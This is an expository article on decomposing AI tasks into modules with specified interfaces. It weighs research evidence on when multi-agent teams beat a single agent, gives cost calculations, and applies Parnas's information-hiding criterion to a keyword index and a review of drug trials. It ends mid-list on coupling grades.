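# Splitting Complex AI Tasks into Modules with Specified Interfaces

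## Tasks, modules, interfaces and specifications

Decomposition is the splitting of a task into subtasks whose results a person or a program then combines into a result for the whole. Software engineers have long worked this way, and developers of AI systems now do the same with large jobs they give to language models, such as writing a program, surveying a literature or testing another AI system for faults. Each subtask goes to its own module, a part of the system that a developer can build, test and replace separately. Replacement works because other parts may rely only on the module's interface, which consists of what it accepts, what it returns and how it reports failure. The practice carries over to language models only in part, because developers usually describe a model's subtask in ordinary prose and cannot count on getting the same output twice.

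A large language model is a program that developers train first to predict the next word in a vast body of text and then to follow instructions. It processes text in pieces called tokens, which average about 3.5 English characters in the models of the AI company Anthropic, according to the company's *Glossary*. The context window is all the text the model can take into account at once, including the answer it is writing; Anthropic's *Context windows* likens it to working memory. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest current models, has a context window of a million tokens. At the rate of 500 pages per 200,000 tokens given in Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*, that is about 2,500 pages.

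An agent is a language model that works in a loop. It chooses an action, such as running a search or editing a file, reads the result and chooses again. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes agents from workflows, in which a programmer fixes the sequence of model calls in advance. An agent can also act as a coordinator, assigning subtasks to other agents, called subagents. Each subagent does its subtask in its own context window. According to Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code*, the subagent returns only its result, so the files it opened and its unsuccessful attempts never enter the coordinator's context.

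### A database query engine

In *Specifications*, Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues (2024) explain modularity using the example of a database query engine. Suppose a shop wants a list of its customers in Lyon who ordered something in March. The engine's parser turns the text of the query into a syntax tree, a structured representation of its parts. The optimiser takes the tree and uses a catalogue of the existing tables and their locations to produce an efficient plan, for instance one that picks out the Lyon customers before matching them to orders. The executor runs the plan and returns the rows.

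A developer can replace the parser with an existing one from a software library, provided the new parser produces the kind of tree that the optimiser accepts. The executor's developer need not know how the optimiser arrived at its plan, a separation that engineers call information hiding. The optimiser may change how fast the answer arrives but not which rows come back, so a replacement that silently dropped some customers would break the interface even if its plans were in the right format. When engineers write such conditions down as obligations, stating what the caller must supply and what the module then guarantees, they call the result a contract.

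With language models, it is less obvious what the modules should be. Many programming frameworks treat prompts, tools and models as the reusable pieces. The engineer behind the blog thesephist argues that this is the wrong division, because repairing a failed system often meant changing the prompt, tools and model together, so the fault could not be isolated to one of them. The alternative is to make each task a module, defined as a mapping from a range of inputs to a range of outputs, with criteria for judging the outputs. A question-answering system might have three tasks: rewriting the user's question as search queries, mapping a query to a ranked list of documents, and mapping the question and documents to an answer. The team can change the model behind the query-writing task, and if the queries still score well, the rest of the system should keep working. This is one practitioner's experience,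 but the query engine has the same structure. Its developers defined the parser by its inputs and outputs, which leaves them free to decide how it works internally.

### Statement and solution specifications

Stoica and colleagues divide a task's specification into two parts. The statement specification describes what the task should accomplish, and the solution specification describes how to verify that a result accomplishes it. In ordinary software, the first is a requirements document and the second is a set of tests that pair inputs with expected outputs.

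The task "solve x³ − x = 0" supplies both at once. Nobody can mistake what it calls for, and anyone can check a proposed answer by substitution: x = 1 gives 1 − 1 = 0, while x = 2 gives 8 − 2 = 6. (Substitution alone does not show that −1, 0 and 1 are all the answers; for that one needs the further fact that a cubic equation has at most three.)

According to Stoica and colleagues, the question "What is the longest river in the world?" has a clear statement but no adequate solution specification. A person who needs to ask can't tell that "the Mississippi" is wrong. The statement is a little less clear than they allow, since geographers still argue over the Nile and the Amazon, partly because they disagree about where each river begins. A request for a poem about a white horse in Shakespeare's style has neither a clear statement nor an adequate solution specification. Stoica and colleagues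 call it inherently ambiguous, because no added detail would settle what counts as success, and the user may not know what a good poem looks like before seeing one.

Many prompts are ambiguous only because their writers left out details. "How long does it take to go from Venice to Paris?" could refer to the cities in Italy and France or to Venice, California, and Paris, Texas, and the trip could be by car or by air. Adding these details clarifies the statement but not the solution specification, because the traveller still cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one. Both are easier to specify for a program that counts the word "The" in a file, because the user can state that capitals matter and supply some files with known counts as tests.

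Whether a solution specification is good enough depends on who or what checks the solution. Stoica and colleagues assume an average user, but a hydrologist would find the river example easier to check. In a modular system the checker is often another program, which can use only the knowledge its developer built into it.

### Random outputs and ambiguous tasks

An unambiguous specification can describe a random process. Stoica and colleagues give the example of the M/M/1 queue, a standard model in which customers arrive at random at an average rate λ and a single server serves them at an average rate μ. When λ is smaller than μ, the server is busy for a fraction λ/μ of the time, and the average customer spends 1/(μ − λ) in the system. With four arrivals an hour and a service rate of five an hour, the server is busy 80% of the time and the average stay is one hour. No one can predict how long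 a particular customer will wait, but a simulation in which the average stay was three hours over many thousands of customers would clearly fail the specification.

Modules built on language models are random in this sense. Anthropic warns that identical inputs can produce different outputs even when temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are, is zero. A developer can still specify such a module exactly, say by requiring a valid date in at least 99 runs out of 100, and then test it statistically. Randomness inside a module also need not affect whether its output meets the specification. If a program keeps generating candidate solutions until one passes a fixed set of tests, any solution it returns has passed them.

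Varying outputs are an imperfect sign of an unclear task. Stoica and colleagues suggest looking for unclear tasks by generating several programs from one prompt, comparing how they behave, and showing the user any differences. They concede that a clear question can have two right answers, such as two equally fast driving routes. A more serious problem is that an unclear task can produce the same wrong answer every time. In *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, Richter and Papadakis (2026) sampled programs repeatedly from three coding models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5. One task was to find the maximum value in a list that mixed whole numbers, decimals and text. The programs kept returning the largest number of any kind, but the task's tests required the largest whole number.

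Across three standard sets of supposedly well-specified programming problems, the models converged on a single wrong behaviour in about 3%, 11% and 32% of tasks. When the experimenters deliberately made the descriptions vague or contradictory, the rate on one set rose from about a tenth to more than half. The measure does not distinguish a misreading from an ordinary bug that recurs on every run, so such bugs probably account for some of the baseline. The increase under the altered descriptions is harder to attribute to them.

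Sampling more programs can give a developer good evidence that the model is consistent, but no evidence that the programs do what the developer intended. If k sampled programs all behave alike, then with confidence 1 − δ the chance that the next one differs is at most ε, where k is log δ / log(1 − ε), rounded up. If δ and ε are both 5%, k is 59.

### What specifications make possible

Stoica and colleagues say specifications have five properties that let engineers build large systems out of parts. All five are at risk when the only specification is a natural-language prompt.

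| Property | In the query engine | With only a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiability: one can check whether the output is right | A tester compares the rows returned with and without optimisation | A person judges each output, using knowledge that the prompt left out |
| Debuggability: one can find and fix a fault | Tests for each component let a developer narrow the search from engine to component to function | The model is close to a black box, so the developer rewords the prompt and tries again |
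| Modularity: one can build a system from parts | Teams write the parser, optimiser and executor in parallel | Ambiguity in one part's output carries over into the next part |
| Reusability: one can use existing parts in new systems | A team adopts a parser that someone else wrote | Nobody can say in advance whether a part that worked in one application will work in another |
| Automated decision-making: the system can act without supervision | The optimiser picks a plan with nobody watching | A person stays involved because no one has written down how to recognise a wrong answer |

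Their position paper reports no measurements. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how often models meet requirements that a prompt leaves out. They collected 60 plausible requirements for three tasks (explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products), wrote prompts that stated only some of them, and checked the outputs against both stated and unstated requirements. In 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. The models did best on format requirements and worst on requirements that apply only in certain conditions, such as a warning about the weather.

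However, a model's next version may not do what the current one does unprompted. When Yang and colleagues moved the same prompts from one version of a model to another, large drops in performance were almost twice as common for unstated requirements as for stated ones. An update of GPT-4o between May and August 2024 made it 48% less likely to produce text that a reader could skim. Any system that depended on skimmable text was relying on behavior that no interface specified. Stating every requirement did not solve the problem, because accuracy fell by as much as 19% as more requirements were added to a single prompt. The models are from 2024 and early 2025, and the percentages have no doubt changed since. But developers still change models often, and nobody tests unwritten requirements after the change.

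### Why developers split AI tasks

Limited context was an early motive for splitting tasks. An agent on a long job accumulates search results, files and abandoned attempts until they take up most of its context window. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* adds that recall declines as the window fills, which is called context rot. Subagents help because each may read tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary of one or two thousand.

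Evidence from 2026 suggests that length alone is less harmful than that. In a test reported in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), GPT-5.5's accuracy on a set of puzzles fell from 44.2% to 42.0% when irrelevant problems stretched its context from about 99,000 tokens to 790,000. GPT-5.4's fell from 28.2% to 24.6%. Neither drop was statistically significant, but ten runs per condition could miss a real loss of a few points. The content of the context may matter more than its length. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) describes experiments on five small open models, most of which lost almost nothing to neutral filler, whereas a single statement that contradicted the evidence made the loss 9 to 110 times as large. According to *You don't need long context* (2026), working with long contexts can also cost up to seven times as much on leading open-weight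 models, while frontier models keep nearly all their accuracy when frequent summarising keeps the context short. This finding supports short contexts but not necessarily splitting, since an agent can also shorten its context by summarising its own history.

Reliability is a stronger reason to split a task. Anthropic's guide to building agents recommends a chain of model calls for work that divides cleanly, because each call then has an easier task, although the whole chain takes longer. Smaller tasks are also easier to check. Stoica and colleagues point out that a traveller can verify a plane reservation more easily than an entire holiday in Rome, and that a modular system can leave its arithmetic to a calculator. Anthropic's *Common workflow patterns for AI agents* likewise favours a separate call for each consideration in a complex task. The company's advice draws on experience with its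 own and its customers' projects, which is useful but weaker evidence than a controlled comparison.

Splitting also allows reuse. A team that has defined a subagent for reviewing code can use it in every project, and an improvement to it benefits all of them.

The remaining motive is human oversight. A person cannot read a very large program or retrace a search through a thousand papers, but may be able to check one function, or check one claim against its source.

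This motive owes much to Ought, a non-profit whose researchers presented the idea of factored cognition in talks in the spring of 2018. Developers mostly train AI systems by rewarding good results, which leaves the reasoning behind those results unobserved, and Ought wanted people to supervise the reasoning as well. In its scheme, a person receives a question in an isolated workspace and has perhaps 15 minutes to answer it, make notes or pose sub-questions, each of which goes to a different person in another workspace. Only questions, answers and pointers to larger documents pass between them, so no one builds up knowledge that an overseer cannot see. Ought's *Factored Cognition* presents this as a thought experiment in which you hand up to 100 tasks to fast copies of yourself, each with 15 minutes, and then give every copy 100 assistants of its own. The researcher Paul Christiano had proposed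 iterated amplification, which trains a model to imitate such a group and then builds the next group out of copies of the trained model. In a later note on the talk, the speaker stressed that factored cognition is a research question about whether complex thinking can be divided into small meaningful pieces at all, and is not by itself a method for making AI safe. Ought went on to run experiments on it, and expected one of the hardest cases to be a problem from halfway through a mathematics textbook, because a newcomer would have only 15 minutes to work with concepts that an ordinary reader would have spent weeks learning.

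## Deciding whether to split the task

Splitting a task adds model calls, and an agent that starts from another agent's summary never sees what the summary left out. On some tasks these costs outweigh the benefits, and a team of agents succeeds less often than one agent working alone. A developer can decide in four steps:

1. Measure how often one agent completes the whole task, and at what cost.
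2. Note the features of the task that help or hinder a team, such as how far each step depends on the one before.
3. Estimate the cost of coordination, both in money and in lost information.
4. Split the task only if the extra successes are worth more than the extra cost.

### Measuring one agent

A team of agents makes many model calls, so it can beat a single run of one agent just because it gets more attempts. In *PACE*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) checked nine studies of agent teams for this problem. Teams had beaten a single run in 123 comparisons, but in 53 the advantage disappeared when the single agent also got several runs. Against baselines with several runs or a matched budget, teams scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average.

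One of the nine studies, by Choi and colleagues, tested debate, in which agents answer separately, read each other's answers and revise their own. Single runs averaged 67.0%, and debates among five agents averaged 71.5%. A majority vote over the five agents' first answers, taken before any debate, scored 74.7%, so the debate itself lowered the score by 3.2 points.

A fair baseline gives the single agent as many runs as the team's token budget allows. If K agents work for T rounds and each reads the others' latest messages, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi calculates this number as KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r, where r is the answer's share of the tokens in one run. For three agents, two rounds and answers as long as the prompt (r = ½), it is 6 + 3 = 9 runs. The single agent's answers can be combined by voting only when a program can tell whether two answers agree. For reports and other free-form work, the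 suggested baseline has the agent write several drafts separately, then read them all and write the final version in one more call.

### The agent-scaling study

Much of the evidence on which task features matter comes from Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a scoring method. The latest version covers 260 configurations, each a combination of a model, a benchmark and one of five architectures:

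- A single agent does everything.
- In an independent team, three agents work without communicating, and a program joins their outputs without comparing them.
- In a centralised team, a coordinator gives work to three subagents and checks what they return.
- In a decentralised team, three agents debate until they reach a consensus.
- A hybrid team has a coordinator, but its subagents can also send each other messages.

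The table gives the average success rate of one agent and the relative change with a team. On the finance tasks, for example, the rate rose from 34.9% to 63.1% with a centralised team, an increase of 28 percentage points and a relative change of 80.8%.

| Benchmark | Tasks | One agent | Change with a team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Analysing companies' finances | 34.9% | +57% (independent) to +80.8% (centralised) |
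| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding facts across many websites | 31.8% | −35% (independent) to +9.2% (decentralised) |
| WorkBench | Office work with 16 tools | 62.9% | −11% (independent) to +5.6% (decentralised) |
| Terminal-Bench | Jobs on a computer's command line | 34.4% | −19.2% (centralised), +1.7% (independent) |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing reported faults in software | 52.2% | −14.9% (independent) to −2.1% (hybrid) |
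| PlanCraft | Making objects in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% (independent) to −39.1% (hybrid) |

Averaged across all results, teams made almost no difference (−0.3%). The small differences in the table deserve little weight, especially for SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, where each configuration attempted only 20 tasks, so its success rate is uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way.

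Kim and colleagues gave all architectures the same prompts and tools and tried to match the amount of computation each could use, but the match was loose. A single agent could take 10 steps, while three subagents, each taking three steps a round for up to five rounds, could take 45. Centralised teams also had less than a third as many successes per thousand tokens as single agents, at nearly the same average success rate, so they must have used about three times as many tokens. Some of the gain on the finance tasks may therefore come from extra computation. This mismatch does not as easily explain the teams' losses in Minecraft, because the teams had more computation available than the single agent.

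### Why teams gain or lose

The finance and Minecraft tasks differ most clearly in how much each step depends on the last. To make a diorite wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks into place and crafted the wall. A centralised team gave the recipe to one subagent, an inventory check to another and the crafting to a third. Only the third subagent did necessary work, because the lookup was instantaneous and every agent could already see the inventory. For a finance question about a merger, by contrast, one subagent can read the news while another reads regulatory filings and a third studies the effect on operations, without waiting for one another. A single agent reading the same sources in turn didn't study any of them in enough depth.

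Kim and colleagues found that adding agents lowers performance once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. A strong agent leaves fewer failures for a team to fix, and the team can still fail at tasks the agent would have got right alone. In the regression they fitted to their results, the effect of extra agents is proportional to 0.040 − 0.236P, where P is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations from the average. The effect is zero when P is 0.170, a success rate of about 45%.

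This threshold is a rough guide. The 0.040 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the 0.236 loses its significance (p rises from 0.004 to 0.105) once the analysis accounts for similarity among results from the same benchmark. Kim and colleagues call saturation their most robust finding because another coefficient, for the single agent's success rate alone, stays significant. But that coefficient shows only that tasks easy for one agent are also easy for a team. The rule did hold for 15 of 16 model-benchmark pairs on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. It failed on WorkBench, where decentralised teams gained a little even though single agents already succeeded 62.9% of the time.

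The evidence against splitting tasks that need many tools is weaker. Kim and colleagues argue that coordination hurts these tasks more, because dividing a token budget among agents leaves each with too few tokens to use the tools well. Their regression has a negative coefficient (−0.096) for the interaction between efficiency and number of tools. But single agents are the most efficient architecture, so taken alone this coefficient counts against using them for tasks with many tools. Kim and colleagues also recommend a decentralised team for a task with 16 tools. A developer should probably not reject a split just because the task needs many tools.

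A coordinator can catch mistakes before they reach the combined output, whereas in an independent team they pass straight through. Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplify errors by a factor of 17.2 and centralised teams by 4.4. These figures are estimates, based on the tokens in the agents' logs, of the extra work that coordination failures cause, not of the increase in wrong answers. The number of failed tasks rose by a factor of only 1.1 to 1.3. Independent teams failed on 63.0% of tasks on average and single agents on 53.4%. Central checking helped most with omissions. Agents left out information they had already established in 15.8% to 25.2% of cases without it and 8.3% with it. Adding direct messages between subagents led to more coordination failures, which rose from 1.8% in centralised teams to 12.4% in hybrid ones.

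Communication also grows faster than the number of agents. One agent took 7.2 turns on average, a centralised team 27.7 and a hybrid team 44.3. The fitted curve for n agents, 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724, gives about 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten. Kim and colleagues conclude that on a fixed budget, a team of more than three or four agents leaves each one too little for reasoning, although one of their models, Gemini 2.0 Flash, did best with seven. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) compares these problems to those of computer networks, in which machines also wait for the slowest one and can act on conflicting versions of the same data.

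### Predicting the best architecture

The full regression has 20 parameters and a cross-validated R² of 0.373, so it accounts for about 37% of the variation in success rates among configurations left out of the fitting. A four-parameter version that uses only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches 0.360. The detailed coordination measurements therefore improve the predictions very little.

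Even so, the regression picks the best of the five architectures for 87% of held-out configurations, against 20% for random choice. It only has to rank the architectures correctly to choose well. If it predicts 30% for one agent and 40% for a team, and the true rates are 50% and 60%, both predictions are 20 points too low but the choice is still correct.

The held-out configurations came from the same six benchmarks as the rest, which makes the test fairly easy. Kim and colleagues also tried the regression on three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash, using BrowseComp-Plus. It predicted that the hybrid team would do best with each model, but centralised or decentralised teams did best. A developer with an unfamiliar task will learn more from a small trial comparing one agent with one or two teams than from the regression.

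There is little reason yet to fine-tune a mixture of central and decentralised control. Peng, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination* that some intermediate arrangement beat both fully central and fully decentralised control in five of six settings. But they compared 13 intermediate arrangements with only two pure ones. If all 15 were equally good, an intermediate one would score best by chance 87% of the time, or in about five settings out of six.

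### Estimating the cost of a handoff

Information theory gives a reason to expect losses when one agent passes work to another. Let Y be the correct answer, C the first agent's context, and M the message it writes from C. By the data processing inequality, I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; C), so the message can't contain more information about the answer than the context did. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) infer that a single agent that makes perfect use of its context does at least as well as a team with the same reasoning budget. They tested four models on questions that require linking several facts. A single agent matched or beat five team designs at every equal budget except the smallest, 100 tokens, which was too little for useful reasoning.

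Real agents do not use their context perfectly. When Tran and Kiela deleted or replaced much of the text in the single agent's context, the team performed better than the single agent. Splitting can therefore help if the harm from a long context exceeds the loss at each handoff. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) works out when it does.

Their example is an agent that checks the transactions in a ledger one by one. Each transaction adds k = 400 tokens to its context, and each extra token raises the chance of failure at the next step slightly, by λ = 0.000005. (Strictly, λ and h are measured on a logarithmic scale, which is nearly the same for small chances.) The alternative is a chain of agents that each check one transaction and write a summary of s = 300 tokens for the next, with a loss of h = 0.02 at each handoff. The chain does better when the number of transactions exceeds

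2(h + λs) / (λk) = 2(0.02 + 0.0015) / 0.002 = 21.5,

so it pays from 22 transactions on. If a long context did only a tenth as much harm, the chain would pay only from 202. Fewer handoffs make splitting worthwhile sooner. With the original numbers and a single handoff after the fifth transaction, two agents already beat one on a ledger of ten.

Anchan and Sen chose those numbers for illustration. They then measured both costs for one model on a real ledger task and predicted that teams of agents taking five transactions each would begin to outperform a single agent at 10 transactions. The teams did outperform it at 20, 50 and 100 transactions, with success rates within nine points of the prediction. Because no ledger had fewer than 20 transactions, the results confirm that teams do better on long ledgers but not that their advantage begins at 10.

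### The dispute of 2025

In June 2025, two companies that build agents published apparently opposite advice a day apart. In *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, Yan (2025) of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, argued that every action should take account of all the relevant decisions made so far. The simplest way to ensure this, he wrote, is to use one agent, with a separate model to compress its history when the task is very long. His example was a copy of Flappy Bird, a game in which the player steers a bird between green pipes. The subagent building the background misunderstands and produces scenery in the style of Super Mario Bros., while the subagent building the bird makes one that moves nothing like the original. Giving both subagents the full instructions helps but does not solve the problem, because each still makes choices about style that the other cannot see.

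Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a coordinator that sends several subagents to search in parallel. With Claude Opus 4 as coordinator and Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents, the system outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal research test. When asked for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, the system divided the companies among subagents and found the answers, while the single agent searched sequentially and failed. Running subagents and their tools in parallel also cut the time for complex questions by up to 90%.

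Single agents used about four times as many tokens as a chat, and multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many as a chat, or nearly four times as many as a single agent. On BrowseComp, a related test of web research, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic concluded that multi-agent systems work mainly because they use enough tokens. The 90.2% improvement therefore comes from comparing a single agent with a system that used far more tokens, and it doesn't show how well a single agent could have done with the same number.

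The two companies disagreed less than the titles of their articles suggest. Anthropic advised against teams of agents that must share the same context or depend heavily on each other, and said that most coding had fewer parallel parts than research. Yan approved of subagents that only answer questions. In practice, reading is easier to split than writing, because two subagents can read different company reports independently, while two that write parts of one program have to make matching choices.

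By April 2026 Cognition was using teams of agents itself. In *Multi-Agents*, Yan (2026) recommends having one agent do the writing while others advise and review. Devin's reviewing agent found an average of two bugs in each proposed change, 58% of them severe. It did best when it had not seen the coding agent's context, an exception to the earlier advice to share everything. Yan still considers free-form networks of negotiating agents "mostly a distraction". Both companies sell multi-agent systems and report their own experience, and Yan doesn't compare the bug count with what the coding agent would find by checking its own work for longer.

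### Stronger models

A team adds less when one agent can already do most of the task. Results from three newer models only partly support the title of Kim and colleagues' 2026 journal article, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*. On BrowseComp-Plus, the best team raised GPT-5.2 from 45% to 48%, Gemini 3.0 Pro from 36% to 50%, and Gemini 3.0 Flash from 34% to 48%. All three models have the same score on the study's index of general ability, so a single agent's success on the task is a better guide to whether a team will help than the model's overall reputation. The gains are somewhat overstated because the best of four teams was picked for each model after the results were in.

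Larger context windows remove one reason for splitting. *OrchBench* (2026) simulated teams of agents and found that their average quality advantage over a single agent fell from 0.302 to 0.007 as the context limit rose from 16,000 to 128,000 tokens. At the higher limit, teams did worse in 82% of model-problem pairings. They kept a large advantage (0.362) on problems with 100 subtasks, where a single agent still had to compress its context 240 times on average. Current models accept far longer contexts, so problems presumably now have to be larger before a team is useful.

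Strong models still score somewhat higher on difficult tests when they work in teams. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) reports that a multi-agent mode raised GPT-5.6's score on Terminal-Bench from 88.8% to 91.9%, at a higher cost. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reports 83.7% on BrowseComp for one agent and 86.6% for a team. Both single agents were already far above the 45% threshold, yet the teams had 28% fewer failures in the first case and 18% fewer in the second. Neither comparison gave the single agent the same budget as the team, so a single agent making more attempts might have done as well.

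The quality of the split may matter more than the strength of the model. Anchan and Sen cite a test in which six automated frameworks for building agent teams mostly did worse than repeated runs of one agent. Those frameworks also failed on one task with a lot of context, but a split designed by an expert raised GPT-5's score on that task from 57.0 to 96.5. Very weak models may gain little from any split. *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026) found that the benefit depends on how well the underlying model reasons.

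Developers can also save money by using smaller models. Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* that teams of small models could outperform much larger single models on tool-based tasks. The coordinator's ability mattered most in their tests. Kim and colleagues found the reverse on BrowseComp-Plus, where strong subagents under a weak coordinator did better than weak subagents under a strong one. A developer who can afford only one strong model could try it in each role.

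### Weighing benefit against cost

Suppose a single agent succeeds on 38% of tasks at $2 per task, and the split version succeeds on 50% at $5 per task. For every 100 tasks, splitting yields 12 more successes and costs $300 more, or $25 for each extra success. Splitting is therefore worthwhile only if a success is worth more than $25. In general, the break-even value of a success is the difference in cost per task divided by the difference in success rate.

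If a success is worth $40, one agent yields a net 0.38 × $40 − $2 = $13.20 per task, and the split version yields 0.50 × $40 − $5 = $15. If a success is worth $15, the single agent is the better choice, yielding $3.70 per task compared with $2.50 for the split version. The average cost of a success ($5.26 for one agent and $10 for the split version) is misleading because it favours the single agent however valuable the extra successes are. If a failure does harm, such as putting a wrong figure into a company's accounts, the developer should add the cost of that harm to the value of a success.

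If the developer has a test that identifies correct results, they can run the single agent a second time whenever the first run fails, which sometimes beats both other options. The second run is needed on 62% of tasks, so the average cost is $3.24. To match the split version's 50% success rate, the second run has to succeed on 12 of every 62 tasks it is used on, or 19%. If it did as well as the first run, the total success rate would be almost 62%, though an agent that has failed once is often more likely to fail again on the same task.

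The estimates also need enough trials. With 100 tasks for each version, the 95% confidence interval for the 12-point gain runs from about −2 to 26 points, so the split might be no better. With 400 tasks each, the interval runs from 5 to 19 points, and the break-even value lies between $16 and $58. Testing both versions on the same tasks usually narrows the interval.

Finally, someone has to build and maintain the split version. At $40 per success, the split version earns $1.80 more per task than the single agent, so recovering $9,000 in engineering costs takes 5,000 tasks.

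## Choosing where to cut

A developer splitting a task has to choose which work goes into which module. Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, advised developers to list the decisions that are difficult or likely to change, and to give each one its own module. He argued that the more obvious method, following the order of the work and making each step a module, is almost always a mistake.

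### A keyword index

His example is a program that makes a keyword index, which lets a reader look up a title under any of its words. The program takes a list of lines, such as book titles, and repeatedly moves the first word of each line to the end. "History of Rome" also yields "of Rome History" and "Rome History of". The program then prints all the versions in alphabetical order, so the book appears under H, O and R.

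Small experiments suggested that most programmers would cut this program by processing step. An input module reads the lines and stores them in memory, packing four characters into each machine word, the unit of memory the computer handles at once. A shifting module makes a table of where each shifted line begins, an alphabetising module sorts the table, and an output module prints the result. A master control module runs the others in order. Because the modules work directly on the tables in memory, their programmers must all know the tables' exact layout.

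Parnas's alternative adds a line storage module, and only that module depends on how the lines are laid out. A module that needs a character calls the function CHAR(r, w, c), which returns character c of word w in line r. The shifting module offers a similar function for the shifted lines, and its callers work the same way whether it stores those lines or computes each character on request. Parnas then went through five decisions that a programmer might later want to reverse.

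| Decision that changes | Modules affected, cut by step | Modules affected, cut by decision |
|---|---|---|
| The format of the input | Input | Input |
| Keeping all the lines in memory | Every module | Line storage |
| Packing four characters into a machine word | Every module | Line storage |
| Making a table of shifts instead of storing the shifted lines | Shifting, alphabetising, output | Shifting |
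| Sorting the whole list once, before printing | Alphabetising, output | Alphabetising |

Parnas's criterion was information hiding, under which each module hides one design decision from the others. Software engineers also speak of coupling, the degree to which modules depend on each other's details, and cohesion, the degree to which a module's contents belong together. Cutting the index program by step produces high coupling, since a new memory layout affects every module. The line storage module has high cohesion, because everything in it serves one decision.

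Even a carefully designed interface can reveal too much. Parnas's shifting module guaranteed that all the shifts of one line would come before those of the next. The rest of the program did not need this guarantee. It ruled out a version that produced the shifts already in alphabetical order, which would have left the alphabetising module with almost nothing to do. Parnas considered this his own design error.

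He supported his criterion with examples, not measurements. One was the index program, which a good programmer could write in a week or two, and he admitted that it was too small for the benefits of modules to matter. He had also built a translator for a programming notation, and found that the same division into modules worked for a compiler and several kinds of interpreter, even though these run very differently. The method's main weakness is that developers have to foresee which decisions will change. If they guess wrong, a change can still affect many modules.

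### A review of 40 drug trials

Suppose a team wants AI agents to review reports of 40 trials of a drug for high blood pressure. Cutting by stage gives four modules: screening, extraction, analysis and writing. The team at first accepts only patients aged 18 or over, then lowers the limit to 16. The instructions for all four modules must now change. The screening instructions contained the old limit. The extraction instructions told an agent to copy only the adults' figures from trials that report age groups separately. The analysis instructions excluded results that mixed adults with younger patients, and the writing instructions described every patient as an adult.

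Dividing the task by decision gives five modules. The eligibility module reads a trial report and returns the eligible groups of patients, along with a sentence for the final report that states the eligibility rule. The outcome module defines the result to be measured, such as blood pressure after 12 weeks, and returns the figure for any group. The record module stores these figures and supplies them on request. The pooling module contains the statistical method, and the writing module contains the plan of the final report. If the age limit changes, the team edits only the eligibility module.

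| Change | Modules to edit, cut by stage | Modules to edit, cut by decision |
|---|---|---|
| Age limit falls from 18 to 16 | Screening, extraction, analysis, writing | Eligibility |
| Result measured after 24 weeks instead of 12 | Extraction, analysis, writing | Outcome |
| Records hold standard errors instead of standard deviations | Extraction, analysis | Record |

The table counts only the instructions that need editing, but the modules also have to repeat work. If six of the 40 trials recruited patients aged 16 or 17, the eligibility module has to read all 40 reports again, the outcome module has to read six, and the pooling and writing modules each have to run once more. With information hiding, the team doesn't have to search every prompt for traces of the old rule, but it still has to make these model calls.

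Language models also make decisions harder to hide because, unlike conventional programs, they can guess a rule that nobody has given them. An agent that pools the results might notice the patients' ages and leave out a trial because it considers teenagers unsuitable, even though the eligibility module accepted them. The developer has to keep the ages out of that agent's context or tell it that eligibility is already settled.

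On the other hand, models tolerate changes that would stop a conventional program. An agent can often read a table correctly after someone has renamed a column. This tolerance is dangerous when the meaning changes too. If an agent mistakes a standard error for a standard deviation, the system will keep running, but the result for a group of 100 patients will look ten times as precise as it is.

The greatest difference is in the overhead a boundary adds. Parnas saw that frequent calls between modules would slow his program down, and proposed a tool that would merge the modules into efficient code before the program ran. His two ways of dividing the program could produce the same running code, because he defined a module as an assignment of responsibility to a programmer. A boundary between two agents can't be removed before the system runs, so every crossing uses tokens and may lose information.

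A module therefore doesn't have to be an agent. In the drug review, the record and pooling modules can be ordinary code, and the eligibility module can be a short prompt that a program runs on each report. To read 40 reports at once, the team can run 40 copies of one module instead of building 40 different ones.

### Drawing the dependencies

A list of decisions does not show which subtasks have to wait for others. For this, a developer can draw the task as a graph, with a point for each subtask and an arrow to every subtask that needs its result. Yu (2026), in *AdaptOrch*, has a language model draft the graph. The prompt asks it to list the subtasks, the inputs each one needs from the others, its likely size, and how closely it is coupled to the subtasks it depends on. There are four grades of coupling:

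- None (0): the outputs are fully independent.
- Weak (0.3): shared context would help but is not required.
- Strong (0.7): one subtask's output is a direct input to the other.
- Critical (1.0): the two results must be coherent in meaning.

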